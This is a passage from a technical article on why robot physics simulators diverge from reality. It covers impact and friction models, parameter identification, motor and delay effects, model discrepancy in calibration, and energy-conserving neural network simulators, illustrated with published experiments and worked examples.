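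The definition of restitution also varies. *On a paradox in the impact dynamics of smooth rigid bodies* sorts the proposed laws into three kinds. Newton's compares velocities before and after, Poisson's compares impulses, and a more recent one by Stronge compares energies. Without friction, all three give the same answer. With friction they can disagree, and Wang and Mason (1992), in *Two Dimensional Rigid Body Collisions with Friction*, recommend Poisson's because Newton's, unlike Poisson's, can imply an energy gain. An energy check can reject a rule whose results fall outside the ellipse, but it can't rank rules whose results stay inside. Theory offers little help either, because, as Vouga and colleagues explain, nobody can feasibly simulate the small vibrations, sounds and heating that absorb the energy of a collision, so every law for the loss is an empirical summary.

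Occasionally the rigid-body idealization allows no outcome, rather than too many. *On a paradox in the impact dynamics of smooth rigid bodies* proves that in some rare collisions between two smooth, frictionless convex bodies, every subsequent motion that conserves momentum, angular momentum and energy makes one body pass into the other. Real bodies always have some motion after a collision, so the fault must lie in the assumption that they are rigid.

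### 1,718 recorded impacts

Fazeli and colleagues tested six common impact models on real collisions. A robot dropped a flat plastic object onto an aluminium surface, between two lubricated sheets of glass that kept it in a vertical plane. Cameras tracked its position and rotation 250 times a second. The researchers removed recordings with tracking faults, which left 1,718 of 2,000 drops. One of their filters kept only recordings in which energy stayed constant while the object was in the air and decreased when it hit the surface.

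For each impact, they calculated the impulse from the measured velocities and checked whether each model could produce it with any values of its two parameters. The weakest model could do so for 36 percent of impacts and the best for 46 percent. So for each model, more than half of the real impacts were impossible to reproduce exactly, however it was tuned. One reason was backspin, which occurred in the experiment but which none of the six models can predict.

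The fitted friction coefficients were also far below the measured one. The researchers measured a coefficient of 0.3 by sliding the same plastic on aluminium down an incline. The values that best predicted the impacts ranged from 0.06 to 0.12, depending on the model, and using 0.3 instead made the predictions significantly worse. Fazeli and colleagues think the fitted value makes up for effects the models leave out, such as small dents and vibrations. When they fitted each impact separately, the best μ varied widely. In these models, μ works more like an adjustable factor for the sideways impulse than a surface property.

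The shares count only exact matches, so an impact just outside a model's range counts the same as one far outside it. Measurement noise must have pushed some impacts out of range. The researchers designed the apparatus to keep this noise small, but they say they can't fully separate its effects from errors due to the rigid-body assumption.

*Learning Data-Efficient Rigid-Body Contact Models* (2017), a second study of the same drops by the same team, gives a better idea of how much error rigidity introduces. It calculated how well any rigid model with a single contact point could do, by choosing the best lawful impulse for each impact after seeing the result. Statistical models trained on the data came close to this bound but could not beat it when they were limited to a push at one point. Models that could also apply a twist, as a small patch of contact does, beat it by a wide margin after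 about 300 training examples. Some of the error therefore comes from the idealization itself, and no choice of rule or parameter within it would remove that part.

### Tossed cubes and a jumping robot

Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, reached a more favourable verdict. They compared the simulators Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet with 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table, and compared Drake and MuJoCo with 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. For each simulator, they fitted friction and two parameters describing contact stiffness and damping. Drake lets bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart with a stiff spring, MuJoCo softens the rigid-contact rules to make them faster to solve, and Bullet keeps the rigid rules but may stop before it has fully solved them.

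Averaged over whole tosses, the simulated cube's position was off by 14 percent of its width in Drake, 15 percent in Bullet and 25 percent in MuJoCo. Its orientation was off by 17 to 22 degrees. For Cassie, both simulators closely matched the body's vertical motion during the 50 milliseconds around landing. A wide range of stiffness and damping values worked about equally well, and the paper concludes that users need not identify contact parameters very precisely.

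Friction was an exception for the cube, which slid a lot. Its predicted motion depended strongly on the friction coefficient μ, but the best-fitting values were 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet, while a tilt test gave 0.18. As with the dropped plastic object, the best value depended on the rest of the contact model, so none of the three can be taken as the friction coefficient of acrylic on wood.

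All three simulators got some of the same tosses wrong. Acosta and colleagues found no property that clearly distinguished these tosses, but many involved an edge or a corner striking the table with friction. In others, the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and the two came to rest on different faces. The simulators also reproduced some of Cassie's landings poorly, whatever the contact parameters. When the robot landed on the rear of its feet, the simulated body twisted too much, possibly because a real foot touches the ground over an area and can resist twisting, whereas the simulators used contact points that can't.

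The two sets of results are compatible because Fazeli and colleagues asked whether a model could reproduce the impulse of one impact exactly, while Acosta and colleagues measured the average error over a whole toss. Much of a toss doesn't depend on the details of an impact. Between impacts the cube falls, which every simulator predicts well. The cube also bounced very little, with a coefficient of restitution of about 0.13, compared with fitted values around 0.5 for the plastic object. It therefore soon lies flat on the table in any simulator, and an error in one impact matters mostly if it changes which face the cube lands on.

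Cassie's landings were an easy test for another reason. The researchers fed the measured motor torques into the simulation and followed it for only a twentieth of a second. The feet hardly slipped, so the exact value of μ had little effect, just as every value above 0.11 gave the same result for the disc.

A low average error can also include a few large errors. In all three simulators, the standard deviation of the cube's orientation error was about as large as the average or larger. Because this error cannot be negative, a spread that wide means that many tosses were close and a few were far off. An engineer can rely on such a simulator to predict roughly where a dropped part will end up, but the low average error is much weaker support for using it on a task that depends on how one corner strikes the table, such as throwing a cube so that it lands on a chosen face.

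### Predicting a set of outcomes

If the rigid-body laws allow several outcomes, a simulator could report all of them. *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous Frictional Impact* (Halm and Posa, 2021) presents a model that does this for impacts without bounce. In one example, a phone falls so that two corners reach the ground together. It may come to rest or tip to either side, depending on which corner strikes first.

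For example, a phone 7 cm wide and 14 cm tall might land upright on its short edge at 1 m/s, without friction. If both corners hit at exactly the same time, the phone stops. If the left corner hits first, the impact stops that corner but leaves the right one moving down at 0.75 m/s. The second impact stops the right corner and lifts the left one at 0.19 m/s, so the phone starts to tip to the right. If the right corner hits first, the phone tips to the left. No camera or sensor on an ordinary robot could detect which corner hit a microsecond earlier. All three outcomes conserve momentum, and in each the floor absorbs at least 97 percent of the energy, so all three would pass an energy check.

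Halm and Posa start from a method that Routh published in 1891 for a single contact. Routh's method builds up the impulse in small increments, applies friction against the direction of sliding at each moment, and stops when the surfaces no longer approach each other. With several contacts, they let those whose surfaces are still approaching share each increment in any proportion. Different proportions lead to different final velocities, and the model predicts the set of all of them. They prove that the process always ends and that energy falls throughout, provided that no object is jammed between immovable surfaces. A program approximates the set by sampling the proportions at random. With enough samples, it comes within any chosen distance of every outcome with any chosen probability.

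A set of possible outcomes is more useful than one prediction with an error margin. For the phone, the average of tipping left and tipping right is a small hop straight up with no rotation, which isn't a possible outcome. Halm and Posa warn that a program that learns or plans a motion in an ordinary simulator may inadvertently rely on an ambiguous outcome. In their example, a simple two-legged walker takes a very wide step. When the front foot lands, the back foot may lift, slide or stay where it is, and an ordinary simulator shows only one of these. A controller that can handle all of them doesn't depend on which one the simulator shows.

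The set may include outcomes that never happen in reality, and a controller that guards against them will be more cautious than necessary. Seghete and Murphey instead tried to avoid the ambiguity by adjusting the shape and gait of a simulated running robot until its simultaneous impacts had only one possible outcome under their model. That works for a robot that is still being designed, but not for one that has to handle whatever objects it meets.

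Set-valued models address only part of the problem. With a single contact, Halm and Posa's model reduces to Routh's method, so it doesn't supply the missing outcomes in Fazeli's experiment, where the object touched the surface at one point. The model also assumes that contact points can't resist twisting. The user supplies the friction coefficient, and if that value is wrong, the set of predicted outcomes may not include what the real object does.

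## Wrong parameter values and missing physical effects

A simulator with good contact rules can still use a wrong parameter value, such as a friction coefficient the user entered incorrectly, or leave out a physical effect, such as the short delay before a motor responds to a command. Measuring the real system can correct a wrong value, but a missing effect also requires a change to the program.

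### Does any parameter value make the simulator right?

The two errors differ in whether any choice of parameter values would make the simulator right. Let η(x, θ) be its prediction under conditions x with parameters θ, and let ζ(x) be what the real system does. If a single θ makes η(x, θ) match ζ(x) under all the conditions of the intended use, to the accuracy the user needs, then the simulator only has wrong values. If no θ does, a term is missing or has the wrong form. Statisticians call the remaining difference model discrepancy, which *Learning model discrepancy* (Gardner, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) defines as the mismatch between a simulator and reality when the true parameters are known.

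The braking block shows why the test needs more than one condition. Correcting the friction coefficient from 0.8 to 0.5 repairs the predictions at every speed. With the oil-like drag, no single coefficient gives the right slide from both 4 m/s and 2 m/s. Recordings at a single speed could not distinguish these two errors.

The engineer fits the parameter separately under different conditions and checks whether the best value stays the same. If it changes, the model probably lacks a physical effect, although a real property can also change, for example when rubber warms up. The best-fitting friction coefficients in the dropped-object experiment varied widely in this way.

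Whether an error is a wrong parameter value or a missing effect depends on the program as well as on the physics. A simulator with its delay setting left at zero has a wrong value, and one with no delay setting is missing an effect, but both predict the same motion. Aljalbout and colleagues also distinguish parameterization errors from modeling errors. They warn that system identification may be ineffective when the model makes a fundamentally false assumption, such as treating a soft object as rigid.

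### When measurements can identify a value

A recording can reveal a parameter only if the parameter changes the recorded motion. The sliding block's stopping distance does not depend on its mass, so no number of recorded slides will show whether the block weighs 1 kg or 3 kg. The difference matters when a robot has to push the block, because a heavier block takes more force to push.

Sliding friction is one of the easier values to measure. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a low-cost four-legged research robot, reports a coefficient of 0.6, measured by placing the robot on a tilted plate of the floor material. The coefficient is the tangent of the angle at which gravity and sliding friction balance, so 0.6 corresponds to a slope of 31 degrees.

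Inertia is harder to model accurately, partly because much of it is in the motors. A gearbox that slows a motor by a factor r multiplies the rotor's inertia at the joint by r². Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, studied a hip motor with a gear ratio of 5.6, which multiplies the rotor's inertia by about 31. The rotor supplies more than two thirds of that drive's inertia, so a robot model built from the masses of the visible parts can miss much of the total. For one leg design, *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) found that adding the inertia of the motors and linkages raised the largest entry of the mass matrix by 76.5 percent. According to Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, such errors distort the torques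 a two-legged robot needs for balance.

Motor gains raise a subtler problem. A typical joint controller applies a torque P(q̂ − q) towards the target angle q̂, like a spring, and a torque −Dq̇ against the motion, like a damper. P and D are its gains. For a joint with inertia I and damping d, the motion follows

I q̈ + d q̇ = P(q̂ − q) − D q̇

Doubling the inertia I, the damping d and the gains P and D multiplies both sides of the equation of motion by two and leaves the motion unchanged. Bjelonic and colleagues conclude that recordings of the joint angle cannot identify all four, so they treat the gains as known and fit only the rest. If the real gains are 10 percent higher than the engineer believes, the fitted inertia and damping come out about 10 percent too low, and the simulated joint still follows the recording perfectly. The error shows when an outside push of known size acts on the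 joint. The push does not scale with the other terms, so the simulated joint responds too strongly.

Researchers can check a fitted parameter by attaching a known weight. Bjelonic and colleagues bolted the drive to a frame, attached a 503-gram mass at different distances from the axis and compared the fitted inertia with the calculated value. The two agreed to within 2 percent for the bare drive, 6 percent with the mounting arm and 15 percent with the mass attached.

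The recorded motion also has to depend measurably on the parameter being estimated. *Around the World* (2026), a study of a 270-gram walking robot, notes that a joint's effective stiffness and its motor inertia become hard to tell apart once the motor reaches its torque limit. Demanding more torque then has no effect, so the recording contains little information about stiffness. The study restricted stiffness to a narrow range around the manufacturer's setting. Bjelonic and colleagues hang their robots in the air for a similar reason. On the ground, the weight of the body outweighs the inertia of the legs and drives by a factor of 10 to 100, which would mask the effect of the parameters they want to estimate.

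### Effects with no term in the simulator

Bao and colleagues write that simulators often treat motors as perfect sources of torque. Real motors have limits, delays, gears and a power supply. A simulator that leaves these out can still pass an energy check, because the energy totals balance for any motor torque, just as they do for any friction coefficient. The check does not test whether a real motor could have delivered that torque at that moment.

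**Torque limits.** A turning motor generates a voltage of its own that opposes the supply. The faster it turns, the less current flows and the less torque it can produce:

τ = k(V − kω)/R

where V is the supply voltage, ω the speed, R the electrical resistance of the windings and k a constant of the motor. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, identified these constants for the small servo motors of a robot hand. At 5 volts, with a current limit of 1.8 amperes and friction ignored, such a motor can deliver 1.03 N·m when it is nearly still but only 0.11 N·m at 8 radians per second. (The hand itself runs its motors at lower voltages.) A simulator that allows the peak torque at every speed would deliver nearly ten times too much power at 8 radians per second. The simulated finger gains exactly the energy that the simulated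 motor puts in, so the account balances.

Including electrical energy in the energy balance would not reveal the error. Driving 1.8 amperes through the motor at that speed takes 8.8 volts, or 15.8 watts, of which 8.2 become motion and 7.5 become heat in the windings, so the balance holds apart from rounding. The real motor cannot do this because its supply provides only 5 volts, which is a limit of the device, not a conservation law. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that assuming peak torque at every speed can teach a policy to request infeasible motions.

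**Delay.** Suppose a controller pulls a joint back to its target with a torque of −Kq, where q is the joint's angle from the target, but uses a measurement of q taken a time T earlier. For a short delay, the torque is approximately −Kq + KTq̇. The second term pushes in the direction of motion, so it adds energy to the oscillation that the controller should suppress. With K = 20 N·m/rad, T = 15 milliseconds, a joint inertia of 0.05 kg·m² and a damping of 0.2 N·m·s/rad, KT is 0.3 N·m·s/rad, which exceeds the damping. The real joint's swings more than double in size every second, while in a simulator without delay they shrink by 86 percent per second. Energy is conserved in both cases, because the motor supplies the energy that the growing swings gain and friction removes the energy that the shrinking swings lose.

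**Gear backlash.** Gear teeth have a small gap between them, so when a motor reverses, it turns a little before the joint follows. *Closing the Reality Gap* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) approximates this in a simulated hand by setting the torque to zero whenever the joint is within a small angle of its target. Real backlash also depends on which side of the gap the teeth last touched. One degree of play moves the tip of a 10 cm finger by 1.7 mm. While the teeth are apart, the motor does no work on the finger. A simulator without the gap has the motor do a little work during that interval, which moves the simulated finger.

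**Joint friction.** Without a friction term, the heat entry is zero and a swinging limb keeps its energy for ever, which satisfies the check. Chuang and colleagues fitted a model of real joint friction with four parts: one is constant, one grows with speed, one grows with the load on the gears, and one fades as the joint starts to move faster.

**Flexible parts.** A robot arm whose tip deflects 1 mm for every 2 newtons of force will sag by 4.9 mm under a 1 kg load and then vibrate about seven times a second. The bending stores 0.024 joules and returns most of it. A rigid simulation omits both the bending and the energy it stores, so the energy it does track still balances.

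When several motors draw current at once, the voltage that reaches them falls. Chuang and colleagues allow for up to 0.4 ohms of resistance in the wiring shared by a robot hand's 16 motors. At that value, four motors drawing 1 ampere each would pull a 5-volt supply down to 3.4 volts and cut their top speed by about a third. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely model batteries, because the voltage depends on load, temperature, age and past use. An energy balance that starts at the motor shaft excludes the battery, and a simulated battery with a constant voltage would still conserve energy.

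### A four-legged robot in 2018

An early experiment showed how much a motor model and a delay can matter. Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained controllers for Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors, in the Bullet engine. Bullet's original motor model calculated the torque needed to bring each motor to the desired combination of angle and speed by the end of the time step. A real controller reacts to the current angle and speed, so high gains that were harmless in the simulation could make the real motors oscillate. The simulator also delivered commands and sensor readings instantly. Training in this simulator produced a slow walk, but the real robot fell immediately.

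Tan and colleagues first replaced Bullet's motor model with the standard equations above. The real robot still often sank down or failed to lift its feet under controllers that worked in simulation, because its torque levelled off at high currents instead of rising in proportion. They added a curve to the model to represent this levelling off. To measure the delay, they sent a motor a brief pulse and timed how long the sensors took to report movement. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the circuit that controls the motors and usually 15 to 19 milliseconds for the computer that runs the learned controller.

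With both changes, training produced a gallop. It reached 1.34 m/s in simulation and 1.18 m/s on the real robot, so the simulated speed was still about 14 percent too high.

For a trotting gait, Tan and colleagues compared three groups of controllers: one trained in the original simulator, one trained there with random pushes to make it more robust, and one trained with the pushes in the improved simulator. They trained 100 controllers per group and ran the three with the best simulated scores from each group three times each on the robot. All nine did well in simulation, but only those from the improved simulator did comparably well in reality. The pushes alone did not make up for the missing effects. Tan and colleagues also report that controllers failed on the real robot if either the motor model or the delay was missing. The experiment tested only three controllers per group on one robot,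 so it cannot show how large each effect is in general. But it was a fair test of whether these omissions mattered for this robot, because the simulated scores did not predict the failures.

### What recent models measure

Robotics groups now routinely model motors and delays. Chuang and colleagues mounted a single servo on a test bench as a pendulum, recorded 240 movements with ten combinations of weight and arm length, and used the fitted values for all 16 joints of the robot hand. They measured the delay by sending the same slow oscillation to the real hand and to a delay-free simulation, then finding the time shift that best aligned the two. The total delay was 17.5 milliseconds, of which 4.9 was the age of the sensor reading and the remaining 12.6 was attributed to the motors. The simulated joints typically deviated from the real ones by 0.45 degrees with the delays included and 1.14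 degrees without them. Both figures use the same motor model, so the difference is due to the delays.

The improvement in *Around the World* was larger, but it came from several changes at once. With the manufacturer's gains and no terms for motor inertia or friction, the simulated hip was off by about 0.49 radians, or 28 degrees. Fitting stiffness, damping, inertia and friction together reduced the error to 1.7 degrees. The fitted values also gave an error of 1.1 degrees on a servo not used in the fit, so they describe this type of motor and not just one unit.

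Bjelonic and colleagues deliberately fit only a few parameters: inertia, damping, friction and an angle offset for each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot, which makes 49 for a robot with 12 joints. The robot hangs in the air and swings its legs through a range of frequencies, and 4,096 simulated copies repeat the same commands with different parameter values. A search procedure repeatedly refines the values that best reproduce the robot's recorded motion. The fit takes 10 to 24 hours, and for two of the three main robots it gave a delay of 7.5 milliseconds. Walking policies trained on the fitted models, without any randomization of the robots' dynamics, worked on real robots. Bjelonic and colleagues warn against adding parameters indiscriminately, because extra ones can make the others harder to identify.

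None of these groups needed a torque sensor in the joint. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) presents this as an advantage and fits motor parameters from commanded and measured motion alone. But motion alone still cannot determine the overall size of the torques unless the engineer knows at least one mass or gain from another source.

### How fitting hides an omission

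If a model lacks a term, fitting adjusts the other parameters to approximate the missing term's effect as closely as possible, and the result may look successful.

A motor pushes a 0.5 kg cart with 2 newtons of force against 1 newton of friction, so the cart accelerates at 2 m/s². An engineer whose model has no friction will divide the motor's force by the acceleration and conclude that the cart's mass is 1 kg. With that mass, the simulator reproduces the recorded motion exactly. It also conserves energy, since over the first metre the motor does 2 joules of work and the simulated cart gains 2 joules of kinetic energy. On the real cart, 1 joule becomes kinetic energy and 1 becomes heat.

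| Push (N) | Real acceleration (m/s²) | Fitted model without friction (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |

The fit by Lutter and colleagues that gave a pendulum of about 120 grams a mass of 3,000 grams is a case of the same kind. Friction may not be the only cause, since a real machine has many imperfections. But Lutter and colleagues also fitted data from a simulated machine that was ideal except for viscous friction and a little noise. The models without friction gave the pendulum a mass of 340 grams and doubled the mass of the cart from 0.5 to 1 kg. Leaving out friction was enough to produce a large error, though a smaller one than on the real machine. Starting the fit from the manufacturer's values did not reliably help, because the wrong masses fit the data better.

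Fitting a model that omits a physical effect can give the wrong value even for a constant of nature. In Nuclear TALENT's *The ball-drop model*, a teaching example for physicists, a ball falls from a 60-metre tower through strongly resisting air, and a student estimates the acceleration of gravity, g, with a model that ignores the air. The ball falls 1.07 m in the first half second, which the model can match only with g = 8.5 m/s², and 3.26 m in the first full second, which requires g = 6.5 m/s². The true value in the example is 9.8 m/s². In a statistical fit to noisy readings, adding measurements of speed and acceleration made the estimate more precise but left it wrong.

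### A machine with its friction left out

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, studied this problem with an example simple enough to follow in full. A machine turns effort x into work y. Without losses it would deliver y = βx, with a true efficiency β of 0.65. Friction and other losses reduce the output at higher effort, so the real machine follows

ζ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + x/20)

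The simulator is the straight line βx. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the estimates of β that result from fitting this line to noisy observations, with the standard error in brackets:

| Range of effort | 11 observations | 91 observations | Unlimited observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 |
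| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 |

More data makes the analyst more confident in a wrong estimate. With 91 observations at effort levels between 2 and 6, the estimate lies 17 standard errors below the true efficiency. The estimate also falls as the range moves to higher effort, which is a sign that the model omits an effect. Someone with data from only one range would not see this drift, and O'Hagan notes that detecting the curve takes a lot of data even in this simple machine.

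The remedy that Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan examine comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*. It adds an unknown function δ, the discrepancy term, so that each observation z is

z = βx + δ(x) + ε

where ε is measurement noise. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data. For δ, Kennedy and O'Hagan used a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. In its standard form it favours smooth curves and is centred on zero, so it treats a positive discrepancy and a negative one as equally likely.

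With the new term, the estimate of β is much less certain and no longer closes in on a wrong value as data accumulate. Predictions within the range of the data become accurate. But the estimate still misses 0.65, because even unlimited data cannot separate β from δ. For every β, some δ fits perfectly. At an effort of 4, for example, the real machine delivers 2.17, which matches both an efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.43 and an efficiency of 0.50 with a discrepancy of +0.17.

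Only prior information can distinguish between them, and here the analyst knows that friction has no effect when the machine stands still and can only reduce its output. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan therefore required δ to start at zero with no slope and to have a downward slope at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. With this information, the analysis recovered the true efficiency. Similarly, in the ball-drop example, the estimate of g came close to the true value when the prior treated the model as more reliable early in the fall, while the ball is slow and the air matters little.

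Extrapolation, meaning prediction outside the range of the data, needs even better knowledge. Observations between 0 and 4 contain no direct information about δ at 20. Far from the data, the standard Gaussian process returns to zero, so the prediction is just the fitted line. At an effort of 20, the real machine delivers 6.5. The line fitted to data between 0.1 and 4 predicts 11.3, and the line with the true efficiency predicts 13. Using the true efficiency therefore makes this prediction worse, because the model still leaves out friction. A prior that encodes how losses grow at high effort could correct it, but that knowledge has to come from physics or from experiments at high effort.

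In O'Hagan's second example, a simulator fails to extrapolate in time. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools, but the simulator uses the wrong cooling law. When fitted to 91 readings from the first time unit, it predicts a peak temperature of 19.4 after 5.0 units, but the real peak is 12.2 after 2.2 units.

### When an effective value is good enough

Many engineers would reply that they need a simulator that predicts the motion, not the true efficiency or mass, and that a parameter that compensates for some missing physics can give them one. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends modeling the dynamics that matter for the task rather than trying to copy the world perfectly. O'Hagan allows for this view by distinguishing physical parameters, whose true values matter, from tuning parameters, which only have to make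 the model fit.

The reply is often right. If the motor always pushes the cart with 2 newtons, a mass of 1 kg gives perfect predictions. Bjelonic and colleagues found a real example in their hip motor, whose built-in software compensates for friction and magnetic unevenness. Switching the software on raised the fitted inertia by a constant 0.0081 kg·m², about half the inertia of the bare drive. No physical mass accounts for the increase, but the robot walks with the software on, so a simulator with this "virtual inertia" predicts its motion better than one with the true value. Some effects can be left out without adjusting any parameter to compensate. Chuang and colleagues left out the small bumps that tracking markers made on their test objects, and the policies still worked on the real hand.

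An effective value is reliable only under the conditions in which it was fitted. Switching off the motor's software removes the virtual inertia, and a simulator that still includes it gives the bare drive about 49 percent too much inertia. A change in the controller's gains, the load, the temperature or the battery charge can also make the fitted value wrong. Bjelonic and colleagues therefore recommend test movements that cover at least twice the highest frequency expected in the robot's walk. For robots walking at 1 m/s, they put that frequency at about 1 Hz, so a test up to 2 Hz is enough.

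Fitting a simulator to walking gives much less assurance that it will be accurate for sprinting. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, torque limits and delays matter most in fast or precise movements, where small model errors can substantially change what the robot can do.

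## Learned simulators that conserve energy and follow the wrong law

A neural network can also serve as a simulator. It is a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the formula reproduces recorded motion. Almost everything in such a simulator comes from data, so it can go wrong in more ways than an engine with a few fitted parameters. But developers can use neural networks to test the effect of building in energy conservation, by including it in one network, leaving it out of another and training both on the same recordings.

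### How a Hamiltonian network works

A plain network takes the positions q and momenta p of some bodies and outputs the rates at which they change. Nothing ties those rates to an energy, so small errors can add or remove energy at every step. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, proposed a different design:

1. The network takes q and p and outputs a single number, H(q, p), which plays the part of the energy.
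2. The program calculates how steeply H rises or falls as each position and momentum changes.
3. Hamilton's equations, q̇ = ∂H/∂p and ṗ = −∂H/∂q, turn these slopes into predicted rates of change.
4. Training compares the predicted rates with the recorded ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.
5. To predict a trajectory, the program starts from a known state and adds up the predicted changes step by step.

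The recordings contain no energy values, so the network has to find a function H whose slopes fit the motion. The resulting motion conserves H, whatever function the network finds.

The guarantee applies only to the learned energy. If a network learned a stiffness of 100 for the earlier spring, whose real stiffness is 64, its learned energy would stay constant while the true energy of the predicted motion rose and fell.

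Greydanus and colleagues trained a plain network and a Hamiltonian network on 25 short, noisy recordings of a simulated spring. Both fitted the recorded rates of change about equally well, but over long predictions only the plain network's motion spiralled away from the true orbit. Conserving energy was a handicap on recordings of a real pendulum, which slowly lost energy to friction while the Hamiltonian network kept its energy roughly constant. Greydanus and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of the design.

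In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) questioned whether conservation explains the success of these networks. Among networks with equal prediction error, the Hamiltonian ones conserved the true energy no better than plain ones. Training matches only the slopes of the energy function, and small errors in slope can add up to a large error in the energy itself. Most of the Hamiltonian networks' advantage came from having the rule that velocity is the rate of change of position built in, so they had to learn only the accelerations. Plain networks with this rule did nearly as well on many systems. On simulated walking and hopping robots, which have motors and touch the ground, Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain ones.

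### Three bodies and reversed gravity

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, separated conservation from correctness by changing the law of motion after training. They simulated three bodies under gravity with the potential energy

V = −Σ G mᵢmⱼ / √(rᵢⱼ² + ε²)

where G sets the strength of gravity, r is the distance between two bodies, and the small constant ε prevents infinite forces when bodies meet. The networks received G and the masses along with the positions and momenta, and learned to predict one step ahead. In all the training data G was positive, so the bodies attracted one another.

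Each network then ran for 2,000 steps, 100 times the length of the training trajectories. The table gives the typical drift in true energy as a multiple of the starting energy. The neural ODE is a plain network that outputs rates of change, and the penalized network was trained with a heavy penalty on any change in true energy.

| Network | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | Runs that overflowed |
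|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, predicts next state | 2.6 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 61 of 192 |
| Plain, with energy penalty | 0.011 | 0.33 | 115 to over 10,000 | 0 |
| Neural ODE | 0.08 | 300 to 4,000 | over 10,000 | 0 |
| Hamiltonian | 0.40 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 0 |

Only the Hamiltonian network kept every run finite and below the reporting limit of 10,000. This benefit took time to appear. At 100 steps, the neural ODE and the penalized network both had much smaller energy errors than the Hamiltonian network. Gruver and colleagues tested pendulums and springs over shorter multiples of the training length, which may be one reason they saw less benefit from conservation.

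A drift of 7.1 means the true energy had changed by 710 percent. The Hamiltonian network used the leapfrog method, a time-stepping rule that keeps a quantity very close to the learned energy almost constant if the steps are short enough. A check of the learned energy could therefore pass despite the large change in the true energy. By the end, the squared prediction error was 10 to 14 times the variance of the true motion, so always predicting the average would have been more accurate. Three-body motion is chaotic, so any imperfect model would make some of this error.

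Wang and colleagues next made G negative, so that the bodies repel each other, and gave the networks the new value. They scored each network by its regime match, which is 1 if the predicted trajectory is closer to the true repulsive motion than to the attractive motion from the same start, and 0 otherwise. The Hamiltonian network scored 0 at all three negative values of G, with a squared error of about 2.7 times the variance. It had learned an energy function V(q, G) only from positive values of G, and its design did not determine how that function behaves at negative values.

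A second Hamiltonian network had the form of the coupling built in:

V(q, G) = G · U(q), so that force = −G ∂U/∂q

This network learned U from the same attractive data. Reversing the sign of G reverses every force, whatever U is, and the network scored 1 at all three negative values of G, with errors between 0.03 and 0.18. Both networks conserve a learned energy, so conservation cannot account for the difference.

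The comparison is unfair, since the second network received the answer in advance and the first had no evidence about repulsion. Wang and colleagues say that the design supplies the sign reversal. The experiment shows that energy conservation adds no information about how a force depends on a parameter, even when the network receives the parameter's value. It doesn't show that the first network learned badly. More data of the same kind did not help. As the training set grew from 32 to 512 attractive trajectories, the error under repulsion rose from 0.76 to 2.67.

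The built-in form must also be correct. Wang and colleagues trained a network with a linear coupling on a system whose force depends on G². It fitted the positive values of G almost as well as the correct form did, but at negative G it reversed the force, which the real law does not do. Its error there was 0.343, compared with 0.022 for the correct form. In a related test, trials at positive G identified the right form only half the time, while a single trial at G = −1 did so every time.

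A learned simulator can also follow the right law and still be unstable. A plain network trained on both attraction and repulsion followed the reversed law but diverged over 2,000 steps. Wang and colleagues also report a network with a linear coupling and no conservation that followed the reversed law. This is weaker evidence because its long runs broke down and they do not count it as a confirmed success in their appendix. The network with both linear coupling and conservation did best, though its true energy still drifted by 170 percent in one comparison.

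When drag was added, conserving energy became an error. The real system lost energy at a rate of 0.033 under weak drag and 0.091 under strong drag, in the simulation's units, while the conserving networks lost almost none. A version with a separate term for energy losses gave 0.014 and 0.063, which are closer to the real rates but still too low. A network without such a term can only approximate the effect of drag by distorting its energy function, much as Lutter and colleagues' frictionless models represented a pendulum as 25 times too heavy.

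### Small prediction errors, wrong energy

A learned simulator can also predict motion accurately but fail to conserve energy. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, a network that produces its output by gradually removing noise, to predict the motion of a projectile, a pendulum and a weight on a spring. For the pendulum, its mean squared error was only 0.00034, but the energy along its predicted trajectories fluctuated 36,000 times as much as in the reference data. The ratios were 7,500 for the projectile and 23,000 for the spring. The fluctuations were this large even though the program nudged each prediction to bring a separately learned energy back towards its starting value.

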